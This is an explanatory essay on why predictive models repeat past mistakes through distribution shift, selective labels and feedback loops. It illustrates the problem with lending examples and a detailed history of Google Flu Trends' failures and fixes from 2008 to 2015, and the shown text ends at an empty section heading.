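# How Models Trained on Past Data Repeat Past Mistakes: Distribution Shift and Feedback Effects

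## What it means for a model to repeat the past

A predictive model, or predictor, is a rule that uses the known facts of a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, how many people have influenza this week, or which patients will return to hospital. Its makers collect records of past cases where the answer is now known, and a computer searches for the rule that would have done best on those records. The rule then carries past patterns, along with any errors in the records, into new decisions. A predictor can go wrong because the world has changed since the period the records cover, because the records were mistaken, or because decisions based on its output shape the data its makers later use to check and refit it.

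People used past records to make predictions long before computers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins its account with a table that the astronomer Edmund Halley drew up in 1693 from the birth and death records of Breslau, now Wrocław. Halley had no theory of why people die when they do. He estimated how many people of each age were alive, worked out the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and used those odds to price annuities, contracts that pay a yearly sum for life. The English crown was selling annuities at fourteen times the yearly payment, which was too cheap for young buyers and too expensive for old ones. Breslau had a small, stable population with little migration. That probably matters more than it seems to, because a table like Halley's is useful only while death rates stay roughly the same.

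### Fitting and testing

A hypothetical lender has files on 10,000 old loans. Each file is an example, with inputs (income, existing debts, years in the current job, home district) and a label, the recorded answer that the predictor is supposed to reproduce. The label is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. Training the predictor, or fitting it, means choosing the rule with the smallest loss, a number that grows with the gap between the rule's estimates and the labels.

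Suppose 100 of the old borrowers have identical inputs and 12 of them defaulted. The predictor must give all 100 the same estimate. If the lender uses the squared gap as its loss, an estimate of 12% gives a loss of (1 − 0.12)² = 0.7744 for each defaulter and 0.12² = 0.0144 for each borrower who repaid, which averages 0.1056 per loan. An estimate of 5% averages 0.1105, and an estimate of 20% averages 0.1120. The average is lowest at exactly 12%, so minimising the loss reproduces the old default rate. Real predictors also pool borrowers who are merely similar, sometimes across thousands of inputs, but minimising the loss still pulls their estimates towards past frequencies.

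A rule could also score well by memorising. A lookup table of the 10,000 borrowers' names would make no errors on the files and would be useless for a new applicant. So before fitting anything the lender puts 2,000 files aside, trains on the other 8,000, and then scores the predictor on the 2,000 held-out ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the resulting score as an average:

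test error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of held-out cases, xᵢ the inputs of case i, f(xᵢ) the predictor's estimate, yᵢ the label and ℓ the loss. The lender would really like to know the expected error, meaning the average loss over all the cases that the same process could ever produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let the test error stand in for it. The held-out cases must be independent of the predictor, so nobody may train on them. They must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that is, from a process that yields each combination of inputs and label with a fixed frequency. And there must be enough of them. (Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice.)

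Accuracy on held-out files doesn't guarantee accuracy on next year's applicants unless the same process produces them too. The held-out files came from the same source as the training files, so both share any peculiarities of that source. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction*, the usual theory also assumes that predictions can't affect the process that generates the data. That assumption is reasonable for recognizing handwritten digits but doubtful for lending.

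### When a pattern becomes a mistake

The lender wants its predictor to repeat patterns from the past. If borrowers with heavy debts defaulted more often in the old files and still do, the predictor should estimate a higher risk for them. Repeating a pattern repeats a mistake only when the pattern was wrong to begin with or has stopped holding. The fitting procedure is the same in each case, so an old default rate of 12% gives an estimate of 12% whether it reflects real defaults, a clerk's errors or an economy that no longer exists. To tell these cases apart, the lender needs information that the training labels do not contain, such as newer outcomes or a better record of the old ones.

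Suppose the files are accurate and a recession follows. Of the next 100 borrowers with the same inputs, 24 default, but the predictor still gives each a 12% chance of default. This is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produces the cases the model is used on. Theorists distinguish changes in the mix of inputs, in the frequency of outcomes, and in the relation between the two. A doubling of the default rate is plausible. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that mortgage default rates changed tenfold during the 2008 housing crisis.

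Smaller shifts can be hard to notice. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, fitted predictors to loans that the online platform LendingClub issued in 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The default rate in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, but the predictors ranked borrowers by risk as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, was between 0.61 and 0.66 in both years, where 0.5 is guessing. Only their estimated probabilities of default were wrong. A lender that only ranks applicants might not have noticed a problem, but one that sets interest rates by the estimated probability would have undercharged for risk.

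Several changes can also happen at once and partly offset each other. After the crisis, banks turned away many of their riskiest applicants, which lowered default rates, but the weaker economy made a given borrower more likely to default. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) separates the two effects for borrowers with credit scores below 706. In 2010, 2.77% of them defaulted, compared with the 2.4% estimated by a predictor from before the change. The raw default rate had fallen, so a lender looking only at that rate would have concluded that its predictor was too cautious.

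The change can also come from lenders themselves. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines American subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when lenders were selling more and more of their loans to investors. This gave lenders a reason to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when unreported ones pointed to a weaker borrower. The relation between the reported characteristics and default changed, and the statistical models used to predict default did not allow for it.

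A lender that retrains on newer loans to escape old patterns can introduce a new error through the labels, because new loans have had little time to default. A loan that will default in its fifth year is still labeled good in its second. When Yin and colleagues trained predictors on incomplete mortgage labels like these, the estimated default rates for the six most recent years of lending were too low, with a median error of 59–66%.

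### When the files were wrong from the start

Labels can be wrong because of prejudice as well as age. Suppose the invented lender's loan officers spent years turning down applicants from one district out of prejudice, and whoever prepared the files recorded every refusal as a bad risk. Of 100 applicants from the district, 12 would have defaulted if given loans, the same rate as elsewhere. The officers refused 60 of them without regard to risk. About five of the 40 who got loans defaulted, so the files show 65 bad risks in 100, and a predictor fitted to them puts the district's risk at 65%. The held-out test will not expose this error, because the held-out files contain the same false entries in about the same proportion and the predictor gets a good score for reproducing them.

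Lenders do label refused applicants "bad". Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, list this among the simple techniques popular in credit scoring. They could measure its effect because Monedo, a lender of small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. A predictor fitted only to the accepted borrowers had an AUC of 0.798 on the random sample. Adding the refused applicants with the label "bad" cut the AUC to 0.668. This is not evidence that Monedo refused anyone unfairly. Its judgement had some value, since 39% of the borrowers it accepted in the ordinary way went at least three months without paying, against 66% in the random sample. The AUC fell because labelling every refused applicant "bad" treated Monedo's judgement as always right, when it was only often right.

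An organisation can also go wrong even when its records are accurate, if it trains a model on a poor proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one it cares about.

### When the files cannot correct themselves

Now suppose the lender removes the false entries and leaves refused applicants without a label. Only ten borrowers from the district remain on file, and three of them defaulted. This is ordinary bad luck, since with a true default rate of 12%, three or more defaults in ten loans will occur about one time in nine. The predictor estimates a 30% default rate, which is above the lender's limit of 20%, so the lender refuses everyone from the district. A year later, the lender retrains the predictor on the same ten loans and gets 30% again.

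If chance had instead produced an estimate of 2%, the lender would have made the loans, seen more defaults than it expected and revised the figure. When an estimate is so high that the lender refuses the applicants, it doesn't discover the error, because they never get the chance to repay. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes recorded only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes how whole groups of applicants can stay shut out of the training data in this way. One safeguard it examines is approving some applicants at random. Monedo's 1,967 loans show how expensive such a safeguard can be, since two thirds of them went bad.

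The lender is in a feedback loop, in which predictions affect the data later used to judge or retrain the predictor. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts such loops by the part of the process that the decision affects. In the district's case, the decision controls which labels exist. A decision can also change the outcome itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and charges a high interest rate to cover it. The high rate then pushes the borrower into default, which makes the prediction look correct.

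Other loops make the prediction less accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that drivers who hear that a road is clear will switch to it and fill it up. Pagan and colleagues found that loops can perpetuate, strengthen or even reduce a bias, so finding a loop does not show whether it is harmful. Loops can also be hard to recognise. In the lender's data, a predictor that changes its applicants may look just like a change in the economy, since both appear as distribution shift.

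### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers cannot rerun the 2008 financial crisis with different lenders, so the evidence on these failures comes from several kinds of work, none of which can replace the others.

Theoretical results describe what must happen if certain assumptions hold. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem that gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a single predictor. Roughly, the data must respond weakly enough to each change in the predictor. Whether a real lender's applicants respond that weakly has to be measured. Even if retraining does settle, the resulting predictor may be wrong, as the lender with ten loans on file found.

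In a controlled test, researchers fit a predictor to one dataset and score it on another that is later or deliberately altered. The LendingClub study, by Shoeibi and colleagues, is one such test. It measures the size of the mismatch well but does not establish the cause well. The public data leave out loans that were still unresolved, and the researchers could not tell whether borrowers had changed or only the selection of loans. They also planted artificial changes in the data to test their checks. The checks responded clearly only to the strongest change, which altered 9.2% of the labels, and only for some predictors, so they could have missed a subtler real change.

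A simulation can include the outcomes of applicants a lender refused, which the lender's files cannot. Kozodoi and colleagues generated artificial applicants and let a lender accept, refuse and retrain for 500 rounds. Testing the predictor on past accepted borrowers suggested that about 1.4% of the loans it approved would be bad, but on the full range of new applicants the figure was about 21%. The mechanism can therefore produce a very large gap, though the gap may be much smaller in practice. The typical error in the bad-loan rate estimated from accepted borrowers was 20 percentage points in the simulation and 3.6 on Monedo's real loans.

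Field observation of predictors in actual use can show that their performance fell. The cause is harder to identify, because lending rules, applicants and the economy tend to change at the same time, as they did around 2010.

An audit compares a predictor's output, or the labels behind it, with a separate record of what matters, often group by group. It is therefore well suited to catching false entries that a held-out test misses. An audit requires access to the system and a separate record that is better than the original, and its findings apply to that system at the time of the audit.

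A case report traces one predictor through its history. A report on Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated influenza from people's search engine queries, could cover what its makers assumed, when the estimates went wrong, and what they tried next. A case report can prove that a failure happened and sometimes explain it, but it can't show how often predictors fail, because people write up a spectacular failure more readily than a forecast that was roughly right for years.

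## Google Flu Trends from 2008 to 2015

Google launched Flu Trends in the United States in November 2008 to estimate flu activity sooner than official reports did. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, tracks influenza through a network of nearly 3,000 health-care providers. Each week the providers report how many patients they saw and how many had influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning a fever above 100°F with a cough or sore throat. The CDC publishes the percentage of patients with ILI on the Friday after the week ends and revises it as late reports come in. Google could count searches about flu within a day. Its philanthropic arm, Google.org, promised to show flu activity up to two weeks before the official reports, according to *Google uses search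 data to estimate US flu activity* (CIDRAP News, 2008). Forecasters call this kind of estimate a nowcast because it estimates a current value before the official figure is published.

Google trained its model to predict the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like symptoms, as reported by the CDC. That percentage is itself a proxy for influenza, since other infections cause the same symptoms and many people with flu never see a doctor.

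### How the first model worked

A team from Google and the CDC described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009). They began with logs of hundreds of billions of searches from 2003 to 2008 and kept the 50 million most common queries, on any subject. A query was an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" counted as two queries. For each query, they divided the number of searches in a state in a given week by the total number of searches in that state that week. The resulting query fraction accounts for Google's growth. If twice as many people use the search engine and their interests stay the same, the fraction stays the same even though the count doubles.

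The model linking searches to doctor visits had a single input:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits in a region that are for ILI, and Q is the share of searches there that are related to ILI. The intercept β₀ sets the general level of the estimates, the coefficient β₁ sets how much they change with Q, and ε is the error, the part of P that the rest of the formula doesn't account for. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. If 2% of visits are for ILI, the odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, and the logit is −3.89. Using logits keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%.

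Suppose β₁ is 1. If the odds of a flu-related search double, the estimated odds of a flu-related visit also double, so an estimate of 2% becomes about 3.9%. The estimate rises by the same amount whatever the reason for the searches, because the formula has no term for why people are searching.

Almost everything therefore depended on which queries counted towards Q, and the team had a computer choose them. It tested each of the 50 million queries alone as Q in each of the nine regions for which the CDC published figures, fitting 450 million models. Each region had 128 weeks of training data, from September 2003 to March 2007. The computer fitted the model to 96 of those weeks and checked it against the other 32, and did this four times so that every week was used once for checking. Each check produced a correlation, a number that reaches 1 when two series rise and fall exactly in step. This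 gave each query 36 correlations, four for each region. The team applied Fisher's Z-transformation, which spreads out correlations close to 1, and ranked the queries by their average. A query that matched the CDC's figures in one region by luck was unlikely to match them in all nine.

Ginsberg and colleagues kept the obviously irrelevant queries, even though discarding them first would have saved a great deal of computing. They did so partly as a test, because if the best-scoring queries had been unrelated to influenza, that would have been evidence against the whole approach.

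Next they added up the fractions of the top-scoring queries, trying different numbers of queries, and got the best fit with 45. All 45 had some connection to illness, including 11 about complications of influenza and 8 about cold and flu remedies. Of the next 55 queries, 19 had no connection to illness, including searches about high school basketball, which Americans play in flu season. Performance dropped steeply after they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

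After choosing the 45 queries, the team fitted a single β₀ and β₁ for the whole country, using 1,152 points (128 weeks in each of nine regions). The mean correlation with the CDC's figures across the regions was 0.90. They then tested the model on 42 further weeks per region, from March 2007 to May 2008, that they had not used in any earlier step. The mean correlation was 0.97, and the lowest for any region was 0.92. Throughout the winter of 2007–08, the team also sent the CDC weekly estimates from preliminary versions of the model. On 3 March 2008, these estimates indicated that flu in the Mid-Atlantic region had already peaked, which the CDC's data later confirmed.

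This was a careful held-out test, but it included no pandemic weeks, because no pandemic occurred between 2003 and 2008. The CDC also provided no regional figures for weeks outside the flu season, so the team left those weeks out of the fitting. The model still produced estimates for them, and the paper calls these estimates "unvalidated".

### What the makers warned about

In their 2009 paper, Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain how people would search during a pandemic. Those who fell ill might type the same queries as before, or "panic and concern among healthy individuals" might increase searches and inflate the estimates. They also warned that the recall of a popular cold remedy could set off a false alert. They presented the system as a prompt for further investigation and said it did not replace doctors' reports or laboratory tests.

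*Google Disease Trends*, the company's later account of the project by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, reports that the *New York Times* story on the launch mentioned a query the model used, and searches for it immediately rose. This was a minor feedback loop, because publicity about the model had changed its input. Google kept its list of queries confidential.

The dangers that the 2009 paper spelled out would all have made the estimates too high. The first serious error went the other way.

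### The first wave of the 2009 pandemic

In late April 2009, health officials detected a new influenza virus, A/H1N1 or "swine flu", in an outbreak in Queens, New York. Visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) jumped across much of the country in the week ending 2 May, but Google's national estimates stayed below the usual baseline from May to August.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured how much of the wave Google had missed. For each week, they estimated what percentage of visits would have been for ILI without an epidemic, subtracted it from the actual percentage, and added up the differences over the wave. The total, called excess illness, was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's estimates. These are sums over many weeks, so they don't mean that 10.3% of patients had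 flu. New York City was hit much harder. Its emergency departments recorded an excess of 55.5 points, while the excess in Google's estimates for New York State was 1.3.

Google and the CDC published their own assessment in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). They found a correlation of only 0.29 between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures from 29 March to 2 August 2009. Olson and colleagues judged Google's performance more harshly, yet they reported a much closer fit for the same wave, with an R² of 0.91. R² here is the square of the correlation, so 0.91 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, and Cook's 0.29 to an R² of about 0.08.

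Estimates with an R² of 0.91 can still miss the wave because correlation doesn't measure whether they rise by the right amount. Suppose the true percentage over three weeks is 1, 2 and 3, and the estimates are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the estimates rise only a tenth as much. Similarly, in New York City in 2009, Google's estimate rose by about 0.05 of a point for each one-point rise in excess illness in the city's emergency departments, but the R² was still 0.78.

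Another explanation for the gap between the two national figures is that the teams used different weeks. Olson and colleagues used the weeks from 26 April to 1 August. Cook and colleagues started four weeks earlier and left out the weeks of 27 April and 3 May, because of what they called "tremendous media attention". Olson and colleagues date the peak of the national wave to the first of those two weeks, so their correlation includes the week with the most illness and Cook's does not. Searches probably jumped that week too, given the news, and if they did, that single extreme point could have raised Olson's correlation a great deal. A health official could not have worked out from either correlation how much illness there was.

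The underestimate got worse as the second wave began. *U.S. Flu Forecasts* (2009), a page of independent forecasts dated 16 September, compared Google's figure with the CDC's for the week ending 5 September. Google estimated that 0.83% of visits were due to ILI, while the CDC reported 3.55%.

Cook and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the original model had performed well before and during the pandemic. From March to December 2009, its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the CDC's figures. But the same table shows that the typical size of its errors (the root mean square error) tripled, from 0.6 percentage points before the pandemic to 1.8 during it. Olson and colleagues objected to judging the system by correlation at all, and they seem clearly right on this point, since public health agencies need to know when an epidemic starts and how big it is.

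### The second model

Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009. The engineers kept the basic method but added the CDC's data from 29 March to 13 September 2009 to the training set and made less common queries eligible for selection. The new model used about 160 queries, only 11 of which came from the old one. Searches for complications of influenza, such as the misspelled "pnumonia", fell from 42% of the model's search volume to 6%, while searches for specific symptoms such as fever rose from 6% to 39%.

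Google also replaced the past estimates on its website with figures from the new model. In 2010, the chart therefore showed the spring wave at close to its true size, with an excess of 9.7 points against the CDC's 10.3. Google had trained the new model on that wave, so the close match was a fit to training data. The correlation of 0.945 that Cook and colleagues report for the new model in the first wave was also a fit to training data.

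The replacement makes Google's later statements about its record hard to trust. Copeland and colleagues write that the largest national error between the 2008 launch and the 2012/13 season was 1.13 percentage points, but the forecasts page of September 2009 shows an error of 2.7 points in one week. The lower figure probably comes from the replacement estimates. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, found that a file on Google's site labelled as the 2009 model's results for earlier years held the 2008 model's results. They could confirm this only because the Internet Archive had kept an older copy of the site.

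The new model's first live test was the autumn wave of 2009, and it did fairly well nationally. It estimated the peak at 7.1% of visits, compared with 7.7% in the CDC's data, and underestimated the total excess by about a quarter. It also did reasonably well in the winter of 2010/11.

### Too high for two years

Lazer and colleagues found that Google's estimates exceeded the CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. Few people noticed at first, partly because the winter of 2011/12 was mild. In the first week of January 2012, Google estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%, a difference of just over one percentage point but an overestimate of 64%.

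The next winter brought an early and moderately severe epidemic. The table shows the five weeks around the peak, from Copeland and colleagues.

| Week beginning | CDC | Google Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% |

Google's peak of 10.6% was 74% above the CDC's peak of 6.1%, but they came three weeks apart. In the week of 13 January, Google's estimate was 2.3 times the CDC's figure. Over the whole epidemic, Olson and colleagues put the excess at 73.2 points by Google's estimates and 27.3 by the CDC's. Google's chart showed by far the worst flu season in more than a decade, while the CDC's data showed a season roughly comparable to 2003/04. Google's estimates had also crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks too early,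 as they had the winter before.

The lateness of Google's peak may be a smaller error than it looks. Martin, Xu and Yasui point out in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (2014) that people make fewer doctor visits overall at Christmas, which raises the percentage due to ILI. The number of ILI visits peaked in the second week of January, only one week before Google's estimate did. The holiday drop in visits doesn't explain the height of Google's peak.

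Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, measured the errors in Google's published national estimates for each flu season, defined as early October to mid-May. They report Google's errors as multiples of another method's errors. Multiplying each multiple by the other method's error gives the error sizes below.

| Season | Average error, percentage points | Average error, share of CDC figure | Correlation with CDC |
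|---|---|---|---|
| 2010/11 | 0.33 | 15% | 0.97 |
| 2011/12 | 0.44 | 28% | 0.83 |
| 2012/13 | 1.63 | 60% | 0.93 |
| 2013/14 | 0.19 | 7.5% | 0.97 |
| 2014/15 | 0.23 | 9% | 0.99 |

The correlation was 0.93 in the 2012/13 season, higher than in the season before, even though the errors were about four times as large.

Kandula and Shaman think critics have judged Google Flu Trends too harshly. Across the country and its regions, they found an average squared error of 5.8 in 2012/13 and between 0.27 and 0.55 in each of the other five seasons from 2009/10 to 2014/15, so 2012/13 dominates any overall average. They also note that officials have to act on the CDC's first figure for each week, even though it is provisional. Excluding 2012/13, the squared error of Google's estimates was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's provisional figures. Their correction is fair, but some of the estimates for other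 winters were also poor. Martin and colleagues found that Google came within 10% of the CDC's final figure in two of the 29 weeks between October 2010 and July 2013 when flu was above its seasonal baseline.

### Fit in training and fit in live use

Olson and colleagues compared each model's fit in the period it learned from with its fit afterwards. The figures are values of R².

| Area | 2008 model, training | 2008 model, live | 2009 model, training | 2009 model, live |
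|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The live period of the 2008 model runs from March 2007 to August 2009, so it includes the weeks on which Ginsberg and colleagues had validated the model. The live period of the 2009 model runs from September 2009 to March 2013. Nationally, each model fitted its training period better than its live period as a whole. The second model's improvement in New York is an exception, but it is hard to interpret because the first model's row uses estimates for the state and the second model's row uses estimates for the city.

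The second model's national live R² was 0.73 across all seasons, but 0.98, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.90 for the individual seasons. Within each winter, Google's estimates rose and fell with the CDC's, but their scale changed from one winter to the next. The model estimated about three quarters of the excess illness in the autumn of 2009 and 2.7 times too much in 2012/13, so no single line could fit all the seasons together. Checking the correlation at the end of each winter would therefore have given little sign of the problem.

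### The last two models and the end of publication

Google announced a new American model on 29 October 2013, according to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, more than nine months after the January peak. Copeland and colleagues blamed the overestimate on searches prompted by news coverage, an explanation that other researchers dispute. They described reducing the influence of queries during bursts of media attention and switching to ElasticNet, a fitting method that gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights that add little. When they applied ElasticNet to the previous winter, it estimated 5.82% for the week of 13 January, still above the CDC's 4.52% but far below the 10.56% that Google had published.

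Google's accounts differ on how often it had updated the model before then. In *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, a post on the company's research blog, Stefansen (2014) writes that Google retrained the original model once a year. Copeland and colleagues write that they updated it only once between the launch and 2013, because the 2009 model had kept performing well. Their version matches Kandula and Shaman's list of revisions, which are dated 2009, August 2013 and August 2014.

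The 2013 model did better in its first winter. Lazer and colleagues found its estimates too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. Martin and colleagues found the peak only 9% too high and one week late. Both teams compared Google's estimates with CDC data for the same season, so it is unclear why their results differ, though the CDC's revisions to its own figures might explain part of the difference. Lazer and colleagues also doubted that the new model had captured the relation between searches and illness any better, since lowering all the estimates would also have made them look more accurate.

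Until the 2014/15 season, Google used the CDC's figures only to train its models, which then ran through the winter without further CDC data. Stefansen explained that the final model, built for that season, would take in official data as the season went on, like many of the best-performing methods that academic researchers had published. Kandula and Shaman judged that it was "not a marked improvement over previous models".

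The final version of the model ran for one season. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (20 August 2015) announced that the company would stop maintaining its own site and give the search data directly to research partners, including Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC's influenza division. It gave no reason for closing the site. The old estimates remain public, and the last one in *Google Flu Trends*, an archive kept by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi forecasting group, is for week 32 of 2015.

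## Why Google Flu Trends failed and what would have worked

Google's estimates were far too low in the spring of 2009 and too high from 2011 to 2013, so a single cause is unlikely to explain both. The 2009 failure is easier to explain, mainly because Google later published a breakdown of the searches behind it.

### The missed wave of 2009

Lazer and colleagues argue that the original model was partly detecting winter. Among 50 million candidate queries, some will track flu only because both follow the seasons. They seem to be wrong, however, that the developers weeded out seasonal queries such as those about high school basketball. According to the developers, those queries scored too low to make the final 45.

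But queries about illness can also track winter rather than flu. Cook and colleagues found that related diseases such as strep throat made up 16% of the original model's search volume and antibiotics another 12%, on top of the 42% for complications such as pneumonia. Searches for the symptoms of flu itself made up 8%, and queries containing the word "flu" only 2%. People get strep throat and bronchitis even in winters with little flu. In the training years, these searches all rose at about the same time of year as flu, so a good fit could not show which of them depended on flu. The pandemic then began in spring, outside the usual flu season.

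Cook and colleagues also fitted separate models to single queries. Before the pandemic, estimates from "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" all followed the CDC's figures closely. During it, estimates from "symptoms of flu" still did, but those from the other two were clearly too low. This is direct evidence that people made fewer searches about complications, relative to flu-related doctor visits, than before. This drop is the best established of the proposed causes, but it doesn't fully explain the underestimates, because all but one category of query gave estimates that were too low when used alone.

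Cook and colleagues write that the precise cause of the lower search volume is difficult to determine. Queries that track winter would produce this pattern, but so might the unusually young age of the patients. Some people also switched to new search terms. "Swine flu" was a popular query in 2009, but the model could not use it because the phrase had not risen and fallen with doctor visits in earlier seasons.

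A change in who went to the doctor could also have caused errors in Google's estimates, which were of doctor visits rather than infections. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild symptoms sought care more readily in the first wave (61%) than in the second (43%). They describe these figures as shares of doctor visits, which can't be right because flu-like illness never exceeded 8% of visits nationally. Presumably they are shares of sick people who sought care. If so, the same amount of illness produced about 40% more visits in the first wave. That may have contributed to the error, but it is much too small to explain why Google's model captured only about 3% of the first wave's excess illness.

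### The overestimates of 2011 to 2013

News coverage was the first explanation for the January 2013 overestimate. *When Google got flu wrong*, an early 2013 news report in *Nature*, said that several researchers suspected it and that Google declined to comment. Google adopted the same explanation that autumn. According to InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It*, the company already had "spike detectors" to discount surges in searching, but it had designed them for surges of three days to a week, and those in 2012/13 lasted for months.

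The model's formula turns extra searching into a higher flu estimate. Suppose the slope β₁ is 1 and 4% of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, which is odds of 0.04/0.96, or 0.0417. Suppose also that people make 50% more flu-related searches than they did at the same level of illness in the training years. Flu-related searches are a tiny share of all searches, so the odds that a search is flu-related also rise by about 50%. The estimated odds become 0.0625, and the model estimates about 5.9% instead of the true 4%.

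The same arithmetic run backwards gives a rough idea of how much extra searching each error required. In the first week of January 2012, Google's 2.86% against the CDC's 1.74% implies about 66% more flu searching than the model allowed for. In the week of 23 December 2012 the figure was 33%, and two weeks later it was about 150%. (These figures assume a slope of 1. The December one is probably too low because of the holiday drop in other doctor visits.)

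A lasting change to Google's website should inflate searches by a similar proportion every week, so such a rapid rise looks more like a burst of public attention. But the winter of 2011/12 was mild, so its 66% excess is hard to explain by alarming news.

Lazer and colleagues similarly object that the overestimates lasted two years, far longer than one winter's headlines could explain. They add that the 2009 version of the model had given good estimates during earlier panics, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because Google trained the 2009 version on data from both the bird flu scare and the first wave of swine flu, so its good estimates for those periods were fits to training data.

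"The Parable of Google Flu" identifies changes to Google's own search engine as a likely cause of the errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, which could lead someone who typed a general flu query to search for treatments as well. In February 2012 it reported that it was returning possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as "fever" and "cough", which might have prompted more searches about how to tell flu from a cold. Either change could lead a sick person to make more flu-related searches than before.

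Lazer and colleagues looked for evidence of this with Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches whose popularity tracked a given series of numbers. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, closely tracked the errors in Google's estimates. The timing of the first change also fits, since the long run of overestimates began two months later. The second change came half a year too late to have started that run. Google's search blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone, so almost any error would have come shortly after some change. The suggestions may well be part of the explanation, but the correlation doesn't show that they caused the errors.

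Olson and colleagues say only that media-driven changes in how people searched and sought care were "possibly" to blame in these two winters. They also point out that Google's data did not include patients' ages or symptoms, and that an adult might search on behalf of a sick child in another state. Health departments collect such details and can use them to investigate an unusual signal.

### What the secret queries leave open

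Google kept the queries secret. If it had published weekly counts for each one, outside researchers could have looked for the cause of the errors. A jump in treatment searches after June 2011, while other flu searches stayed level, would have pointed to Google's search suggestions, and a surge in all flu searches in January 2013 would have pointed to news coverage.

Google Correlate was a poor substitute because it covered only national data, although Google had chosen its queries using regional data, and because it did not return the few sample queries that Google had published. Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's researchers chose those samples to disguise the real ones. They accept that privacy prevents Google from releasing individual searches but argue that it could release totals. Google could have gone further and compared people who saw the new suggestions with people who did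 not.

On the available evidence, Google Flu Trends is mainly a case of distribution shift, with little sign of a feedback loop. In both failures, the relation between searches and doctor visits changed after training, which theorists call concept shift. Google may have caused some of the later change by altering the search engine that produced its data. But none of these studies shows that the flu estimates changed how people searched. That could have happened if, for example, newspapers reported Google's high figure and worried readers then searched for flu. Searches for one query did jump when a newspaper named it at the launch, but the cause was publicity about the query, not a flu estimate.

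### Correcting last week's error

Google could have reduced the errors without knowing their cause. Lazer and colleagues found that one week's error predicted the next week's, and that the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year. If a model's estimates are too high by a similar proportion week after week, they are easy to correct by comparing them with the official figures and scaling them down.

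For the week of 6 January 2013, Google estimated 10.11% and the CDC reported 4.33%, so Google's estimate was 2.33 times the CDC's figure. Dividing Google's estimate for the next week, 10.56%, by 2.33 gives 4.5%, close to the CDC's 4.52%. This correction works less well while the error is still growing. For the week of 30 December 2012, it gives 6.6% against the CDC's 4.65%, but that is still only half the error of Google's published estimate.

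Adjusting a model's outputs to recent outcomes in this way, without refitting the whole model, is called recalibration. Google could have done this in time, because the CDC's Friday report came out a day before Google's estimate for the current week was final. A real correction would have used the CDC's provisional figures, so it would have been somewhat rougher than this one.

Lazer and colleagues tested a fuller version. They compared Google's estimates with two alternatives by mean absolute error, the average size of the error regardless of direction. Google's estimates alone had an error of 0.486 percentage points. A model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311. A model that combined Google's estimates, older CDC figures and Google's own recent errors had an error of 0.232, less than half of Google's and a quarter below that of the CDC data alone.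 Even three-week-old CDC figures gave better estimates than Google did.

### The case for repeating last week's figure

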